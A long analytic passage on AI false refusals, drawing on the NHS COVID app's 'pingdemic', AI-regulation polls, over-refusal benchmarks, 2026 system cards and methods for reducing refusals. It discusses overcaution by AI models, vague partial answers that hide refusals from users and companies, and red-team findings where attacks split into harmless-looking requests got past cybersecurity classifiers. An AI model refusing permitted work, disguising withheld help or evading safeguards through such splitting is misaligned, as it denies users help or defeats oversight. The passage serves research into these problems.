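*Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,001 people in December 2020, long before the surge. Of the 81 who had deleted the app, about 35% said they did not think it would be effective, 27% said they did not want anyone to track them, and only 11% said they did not want to be told to isolate.

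Avoiding isolation may have become a more common reason for turning the app off in July, particularly among people who would lose pay. Some participants in focus groups described by The Conversation (2023) had turned it off because they could not afford to miss work. One employee told BBC News that a boss had ordered them to turn it off. These people did not necessarily think the alerts were wrong, since an accurate alert would have cost them just as much.

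One man whom Ng interviewed deleted the app for the opposite reason, a missed alert. The app had started a ten-day isolation countdown without notifying him, and he found out only when he opened it to check in at his pub.

Support for the app had also fallen sharply well before the pingdemic. Exley, Boadu and colleagues surveyed smartphone users eight times over 15 months for *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*. The share who supported the app fell from 56% in October 2020 to 40% in November. It was 32% in the first half of July 2021 and 29% in September, a drop of only three points across the peak of the pingdemic. Alerts were already rising by the July survey, so it may have captured some of the anger, but most of the decline clearly came earlier.

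People with little or no trust in the government's ability to control the virus were much less likely to support the app. Exley and colleagues suggest that mistrust of the government's handling of the pandemic may have caused the decline. They also mention faulty "ghost notifications" in the first weeks, so early false alarms may have contributed.

As a remedy, the government changed the app in August to look back two days instead of five for the contacts of people who tested positive without symptoms. Its press release, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, said the app would still alert the same number of high-risk contacts. Exley and colleagues think the change probably reinforced the mistaken belief that the app was not working.

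Willingness to isolate fell only slightly. Ipsos' *Half say they would be very likely to follow instructions to self-isolate*, a mid-July poll of 1,005 British adults, found that 72% said they would probably follow an app alert to isolate, compared with 79% in May 2020, before the app existed in its final form. *Coronavirus and self-isolation after being in contact with a positive case* (2021), a survey by the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 88% of contacts said they had fully isolated in August, down from 93% in early May. But the rate had been stable since early June, so the fall came before the surge in alerts. The survey covered people reached by the health service's contact tracers, who had a legal duty to isolate, and excluded people alerted only by the app.

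### Alerts to people who never fell ill

Most alerts went to people who were not infected. In the app's first months, between 5% and 7% of those alerted later reported a positive test, though others were probably infected without taking or reporting a test. Anyone who lost ten days' pay and never had symptoms could easily conclude that the alert was a mistake.

The app detected exposure, though, which can be real even if no infection follows. People can spread the virus before they have symptoms, and about a third of infected people never have any, so a health service that waited to see who fell ill would have acted too late. These alerts were more like a warning about a tornado that passes a mile away than a false alarm.

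The alerts did indicate a higher risk of infection. Kendall and colleagues found that people who received one were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and 26 times as likely in May 2021. The ratio then fell, mostly because the virus became much more common among everyone else. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, an analysis of 7 million alerts, also found that the app's risk scores strongly predicted who would catch the virus.

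In its first year the app sent about 7 million alerts. Kendall and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 1 million infections and 9,600 deaths, or one infection for every seven alerts and one death for every 730. The estimate is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much people changed their behaviour after an alert. The plausible range for infections prevented is 450,000 to 1.4 million, and even the low end would mean one for every 16 alerts. One of the researchers, Christophe Fraser, also led the app's scientific advisers.

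Some alerts were false alarms in the ordinary sense, such as those triggered by a neighbour on the other side of a flat's wall. *Understanding Trust and Changes in Use After a Year*, by Pepper, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, reports interviews with nine people. One complained that next-door neighbours who never met could ping each other. Another thought the surge in pings showed that the app was "doing its job", because infections were rising.

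A contact-tracing ping is easier to see in this second way than an AI refusal, because the ping might be right about the person who receives it, while harmless users know that a refusal has misjudged them. But a refusal is usually less disruptive than a ping, which can mean ten days at home.

### Whether the anger spread to other COVID rules

Polls in the summer of 2021 found majority support for COVID restrictions, which is not what we would expect if resentment of one safeguard reduced support for others. In the mid-July Ipsos poll, 58% of people thought the government was lifting restrictions too quickly, up from 34% who had said so about an earlier planned date in June. Ipsos' *Majority of Britons support extending certain COVID-19 restrictions, but not forever*, another July poll, found that 70% wanted masks to remain compulsory in shops and on public transport for another month.

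Opinion was similar after the peak. In a YouGov survey reported in early August 2021, 79% of people in England wanted the mask rule back on public transport and 65% wanted social distancing back in pubs and restaurants (McDonnell and Smith, 2021, *English people want to bring back mask wearing and social distancing*).

This is good evidence against a large spillover, but it can't rule out a small one. Rising infections produced more alerts and also gave people a reason to want restrictions, so support might have been higher without the pings. The polls did not compare people who had received an alert with people who had not. Wearing a mask is also a small burden, and when YouGov asked about closing pubs and restaurants again, 74% were opposed. People seem to have judged each rule largely by how much it would burden them, which would also explain how they could turn off the app and still want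 fellow passengers to wear masks.

### Polls on AI safety rules

American support for AI regulation is high and crosses party lines. The polls in the table come from Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and two progressive organizations, the advocacy group Demand Progress (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025) and the polling project Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

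| Poll | People surveyed | Position | Agree | Take the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Companies must "prove their systems are safe" before release | 76% | 12% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | US adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | 8% |
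| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans | More regulation of AI | 66% | 12% |

The wording of the questions probably raises some of these figures. Demand Progress's published results list the question about proof of safety right after one that mentions biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. The full question was whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and few people would want to say no to that.

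The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls seem to be stricter tests of support because their questions mention a downside, slower AI development, but many people may not see it as one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults in a September AP-NORC poll held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. For the majority, "even if it slows down AI development" could be a reason for support.

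The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. Voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute advocates AI regulation, so it had an interest in the result.

None of the questions in the table mentions chatbots that refuse requests or restrict what they will discuss. Someone who wants companies to prove their systems safe may not have considered that a company could do so by blocking more biology questions. A fairer question would be whether people would accept a rule that made the chatbot they use refuse some harmless requests.

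The polls are more informative about distrust of companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards. These figures add up to 160%, so at least 60% of respondents held both views. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports distrust of big technology companies in both parties, alongside majority support for more regulation. Most Americans therefore distrust the companies without opposing the rules, and their distrust may be a reason they want them.

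It matters to the public who writes the rules for AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. But 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Refusals could add to this distrust. The developer who suspected Anthropic of wanting regulators to shield it from competitors had reached that suspicion after one blocked bug fix. A user who shared it might oppose any rule that AI companies supported, even one that independent experts had proposed first.

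No study has tested whether refusals lower public support for other safeguards. Nahar and colleagues, Kireyev, and Pasch studied refusals but did not ask about regulation, and none of the polls compared people who had encountered false refusals with people who had not.

### Over-cautious AI as a political argument

Politicians and companies have made over-cautious AI a public issue. When Elon Musk's company xAI announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer questions most other AI systems rejected.

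The best-known example came three months later, when users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew America's founding fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races. Google suspended the feature that made images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

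Only the second fault is a false alarm. The answer about the founding fathers was inaccurate, and critics objected to the politics they saw behind it. Political bias means treating similar requests differently depending on which side they favour. A chatbot that refuses 10% of harmless questions from both left and right has many false alarms but no bias in this sense. One that refuses 2% from the right and none from the left has far fewer false alarms but is biased. A company could remove the second chatbot's bias by making it refuse 2% from the left too, but this would increase its false alarms.

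President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is mostly about bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias include the Gemini images and a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. That refusal was probably a false alarm too, but it appears in the order because the model treated races unequally.

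The administration that issued the order still supported some other safeguards. On the same day, it published an AI plan that called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks. In June 2026, it imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, because a different kind of restriction seemed too weak.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned another kind of safeguard. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Neither thought a filter had misfired, so better detection could not have resolved the dispute.

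Anger at one safeguard may be most likely to spread to others because they are all called "safety" or "guardrails". A voter who connects AI safety with a chatbot that lectures people could oppose a bill on testing for biological weapons because of its title. Polls so far show little sign of this. Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Gallup found that 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for safety and data security.

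### How many people meet a false refusal

Refusals may have little effect on public opinion because most people rarely meet one. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool and 27% use AI every day, so more than a quarter have had no chance to be refused. Those who do use AI often ask about everyday things. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 people, 60% had used AI to look up an answer and 25% for recipes or cooking advice, whereas the strictest classifiers mostly block requests about biology and cybersecurity. But 30% had asked for health advice and 25% for advice on a personal matter, and a cautious model may also decline those requests.

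People who use AI most have probably met the most false refusals. In Navigator Research's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Even if refusals explained that whole gap, they would have changed the minds of only about one frequent user in 25. Frequent users are also more hopeful about AI, which could easily explain the gap instead.

Visible harms seem to have more influence. In January 2026, after people had used Grok, a chatbot that had advertised its lack of restrictions, to make sexualised images of women and children, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. The episode became an argument for restricting chatbots. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who named AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in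 October 2026. When people chose their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons.

Support for more regulation also rose by six points over those ten months, which included the launch of Fable 5 and the complaints about its filters. If the complaints reduced support at all, something else raised it by more.

National polls could still miss the people who matter most. Legislators who write rules on biological or cyber risks will ask biologists and security engineers for advice, and false refusals interrupt these users most often. If a few thousand of them came to see AI safety as an obstacle to their work, legislators might hear about it, even though they would be too few to show up in a survey of the general public.

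## Whether false refusals can be reduced without letting more harm through

An AI company can always cut false refusals by blocking less. It is harder to do so while still catching as many harmful requests.

The hypothetical filter from earlier catches 99 of 100 harmful requests and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. If the company raises the threshold until harmless blocks fall by 85%, to about 1,500, the filter catches about 95 harmful requests on the same bell-curve assumption, so misses rise from one to nearly five. If the company instead builds a better filter that puts the two bell curves a fifth further apart, it could block only about 1,300 harmless requests and catch 99.5 harmful ones on average, reducing both errors. If the company reported only the fall in harmless blocks, readers couldn't tell which change it had made.

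Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from innocent ones. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models that accept speech, using sentences that sound harmful on their own but are innocent when heard with added background noise, such as the sounds of a video game. The models wrongly refused between 18% and 66% of these recordings. Judging by the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2-Audio each refused about 83% of the same sentences without the background, where refusing was correct. Yet Gemini refused 66% of the innocent versions and Qwen2-Audio only 18%. Some of that gap may not reflect a better ability to tell the requests apart, since a model that refused less often whenever there was any background noise would also do well on this test.

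### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually measure false refusals with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. A typical example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. XSTest, an early benchmark, has 250 such prompts, written by hand. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 automatically and picked out about 1,000 that are difficult even for strong models. They added 600 toxic prompts so that a model could not do well by answering everything.

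*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets AI models against each other to write harder prompts. One model writes a prompt that seems unsafe, and another judges whether it is. A group of models then tries to answer it, and the prompt is kept only if at least one refuses. It joins the collection after a last automated check that it is harmless. Human annotators also reviewed the 1,100 prompts in the final test.

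Zhang and colleagues ran one fixed set of models on their own prompts and on four older collections, including two called PHTest and OKTest:

| Benchmark | Number of prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6% |
| XSTest | 250 | 12% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14% |
| OKTest | 350 | 20% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 40% |

The models were the same in every row, so the differences come from the prompts. FalseReject has the highest rate partly because it excludes every prompt that no model refused. This makes it good for comparing models but tells us little about how often people get refused. As a rough guide, if a model refuses almost nothing else:

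everyday false-refusal rate = share of harmless requests that resemble the test × refusal rate on the test

If 1% of a person's requests resemble FalseReject prompts and the model refuses 40% of those, it refuses 0.4% of that person's requests. It would refuse 20% of a toxicologist's requests if half of them resembled those prompts.

Benchmarks can also make refusals look rarer than they are. Most use single prompts, but *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that false refusals were especially common in complex, multi-turn conversations. Tests of a model on its own miss prompts blocked by a separate classifier, as happened with "What is protein?"

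More capable models did not reliably answer more of the prompts in FalseReject. Of the 29 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 answered the most, at 88%, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half. The smallest Llama model answered 78% and the largest 56%. All of these models are old, but the pattern suggests that false refusals depend more on how a developer trains a model to refuse than on how much the model knows.

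### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. A model that has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should improve in both ways.

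The card does not report how often ordinary users encounter false refusals. OpenAI built its main safety test from difficult real conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Because the conversations were selected this way, a newer model would probably score higher on the test than the existing ones even if it were no better overall.

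The card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports more mixed results. Anthropic says the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But when tested without classifiers or product instructions, it gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. Much of the problem involved illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection, then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. Some doctors would call that good harm reduction, and Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict. With the safety instructions Anthropic adds on its website, both models gave harmless responses about 99.5% of the time.

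Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on real security-related sessions from older Claude models, using only those that an AI grader judged purely defensive. The classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had. In a separate test, where an automated attacker could make up to 400 attempts and learn from each block, they resisted attack about as well as Fable 5's.

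Outside testers at Trajectory Labs found a weakness that better classification of single requests may not fix. They spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known attacks, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, though, they got useful pieces by splitting the attack into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they completed an attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Anthropic's rules allow each of these requests, so catching this kind of attack would mean blocking many more programmers or tracking what a user is building over several conversations.

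### Rewriting a classifier's rules

The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier is the clearest case of a company reducing false refusals in a product already in use. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier switched biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

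Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate. The 85% figure doesn't show whether misses increased, because harmful requests are too rare to affect it much. In the worked example, 99 of 10,098 alarms are true, so a filter that missed all 99 harmful requests would raise only about 1% fewer alarms. To show that misses had not increased, Anthropic would need to test the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both results.

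Some of the improvement also came from changing what the classifier was meant to block, which can be the right decision but is different from getting better at detection. The reduction was also easier because the classifier started out blocking almost all biology requests, including many that were obviously harmless. Cutting the remaining blocks by another 85% would be much harder.

The update probably let through little extra harm, because answering questions about symptoms and schoolwork gives almost no help to someone building a weapon, and questions about virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

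### Training on reasons

A model's own false refusals may come partly from stock phrases in its training data. Developers often train a model on harmful requests paired with replies that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that models learn to link the apology with alarming words rather than harmful aims, and one model they trained this way refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

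They removed the apology and kept the explanation, so that the reply to a request about counterfeiting simply says that it is illegal and has serious consequences. They trained several small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. In a third version, the explanation also named the specific thing the user had asked for. The table shows two of the models, with results from two tests of harmless prompts and two of harmful ones:

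| Model and training replies | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, apology and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Llama, reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Llama, specific reason | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |
| Mistral, apology and reason | 49% and 55% | 1% and 0% |
| Mistral, reason only | 75% and 77% | 4% and 6% |
| Mistral, specific reason | 83% and 85% | 6% and 8% |

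Kim and Kim describe the reason-only models as about as safe as those given the original training, but the reason-only models missed more harmful prompts in three of the four comparisons. Under the bell-curve assumption, Llama became clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while much of Mistral's change could be a shift in its threshold for refusing. Both models resisted jailbreaks about as well without the apology as with it.

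A model trained on only 256 safety examples may rely on alarming words more than a commercial model does, so the gain could be smaller in commercial models. But the method takes little computation to apply and adds none when the model answers users.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on replies that include reasons. These replies distinguish the safe and unsafe meanings of an ambiguous request and answer the safe one. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for useful replies to FalseReject prompts rose from 57% to 99%. The model also did slightly better on three of the four tests of harmful requests and kept a perfect score on the other. On hard OR-Bench prompts, from a different source, its score for useful replies rose only from 45% to 65%. About half of the gain on FalseReject may therefore come from practising on the same style of prompt.

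### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe completions method changes what the model has to judge. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two requests for the electrical details needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. The first is worded like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The second asks for the same details but begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so at least one of the responses was wrong.

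With safe completions, the model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. During training, a grader scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the model receives:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full set of bomb-making instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal and a safe general explanation both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and earns 0.1, while the explanation scores 0.6 and earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without breaking the safety rules, and a bare refusal is rarely its best option.

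OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime and other wrongdoing, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

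GPT-5, the first product trained this way, also did better than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 15% posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 43% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

These results are the best evidence that one change can make a model both safer and more helpful. They are weaker evidence about false refusals, because the largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the model replaced bare refusals with warnings and alternatives. Someone who needs dangerous details for a good reason still doesn't get them. A licensed firework technician, for example, would have done worse with GPT-5, which withheld the numbers that o3 had supplied and suggested asking the manufacturer.

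### Checking after the answer

A company can also answer a borderline request and look for misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic expects the assessments to improve as its models do, and says they have already uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

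A false alarm here need not interrupt anyone, although someone at Anthropic may read a harmless user's conversation. The drawback is that the user already has the answer when the alarm is raised. This may be acceptable for a hacking campaign that takes thousands of requests, because the company can close the account partway through, but it is much less acceptable when a single answer could do the damage. Another limitation is that the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes.

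### Making the remaining blocks easier to accept

Some false refusals will remain whatever a company does, so it also matters how the company responds to the people it blocks. Designers of alarms have long suggested grading them to show how likely the danger is. A graded version of the hypothetical filter could refuse only the most suspicious requests, which would include 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 370 harmless ones. The next most suspicious group, with nine harmful requests and about 9,600 harmless ones, could get a general answer or an answer from a weaker model. About 96% of the users whom the original filter wrongly blocked would then get some help, but so would nine people with harmful requests. An attacker who got one of these answers after a refusal would also know that the last change of wording had worked.

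Partial help is the milder response with the most evidence behind it. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues had 480 Americans each imagine asking chatbots eight questions, some for a harmless reason and some for a malicious one. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Partial help reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, whatever the imagined motive. People still liked full answers best, even when playing someone with bad intentions, so a company can't set its rules by asking which response users prefer.

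The study's version of partial help was also slightly deceptive. When asked for some classic jokes, the chatbot replied that humour has long been part of human culture and often involves wordplay. It didn't tell a joke or say that it was withholding one. Zheng and colleagues say this creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants playing a role for a few minutes may not have minded, but someone who needed the answer could waste an hour rephrasing the question or conclude that the model was stupid.

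Vague answers can also hide false refusals from the company. Users don't report refusals they haven't noticed, and counting replies that begin "I can't" will miss them. On FalseReject, the largest Llama model complied with 56% of the harmless prompts, or 75% when Zhang and colleagues also counted safe partial answers. A company could lower its reported refusal rate by replacing refusals with vague answers, without giving users more of what they asked for. GPT-5's answer about fireworks made the refusal clear by stating what it would not provide.

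The wording of an open refusal makes a smaller difference. A 2024 study by Wester and colleagues found that flat refusals were particularly frustrating. Zheng and colleagues, who built on that study, found that refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic did somewhat better than flat ones, but worse than partial help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how to add explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing its decisions about when to refuse. That should not increase misses as long as the alternatives are safe, but it does not prevent false refusals. Explanations may also become less effective as refusals become more frequent, as seemed to happen in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

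A visible fallback helps users more, because they get an answer from a weaker model and learn that a safeguard was triggered. They can then judge whether the answer is good enough, and complain if the block was a mistake. But a researcher who chose the stronger model because the weaker one had failed gains almost nothing from this.

Appeals would let users contest refusals, but reviewers, like the filter, would have to find a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. Suppose the hypothetical filter blocks 10,098 people and a tenth of them appeal, with harmful and harmless users equally likely to do so. Reviewers would receive about 1,010 appeals, about ten of them from people with harmful requests. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 84 hours. A reviewer who approved every appeal without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and many reviewers might start doing so after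 a few weeks. Appeals may be more useful as examples for retraining the classifier, since that doesn't require an instant decision on each one.

### Verified access for professionals

A company often can't tell from the text of a request whether a virologist or a terrorist wrote it, so it can ask users for proof of who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards, and the company has a similar programme for cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would offer its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

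In the worked example, about 1% of alarms are true. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified biologists, only about 0.01% of the alarms they set off will be true. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, this is roughly where the earlier rule starts to favour letting a request through. The real figure may be lower still, because biologists' harmless work sets off the classifier more often than other people's.

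Nobody knows whether harmful requests are 100 times rarer in this group. Few biologists want to hurt anyone, but those who do are unusually capable. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of his credentials. Criminals also have more reason to steal an account with looser safeguards. A company can limit both risks by keeping its strictest blocks in place for everyone and monitoring verified accounts, though this removes some of the freedom that verified users gained.

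The checks also exclude people. A university laboratory can easily prove what it does, but a student or a retired chemist may have no employer to vouch for them. Some people who qualify won't want to apply, like the developer whose security fix was blocked. A list of people who ask about dangerous pathogens would also be sensitive, even if handled carefully.

Giving professionals separate access could also hurt users who never apply for it. Professionals get the most false refusals and are best placed to explain what is wrong with them. Once they have that access, the company will hear fewer informed complaints about the safeguards everyone else still faces, and may feel less pressure to improve them.
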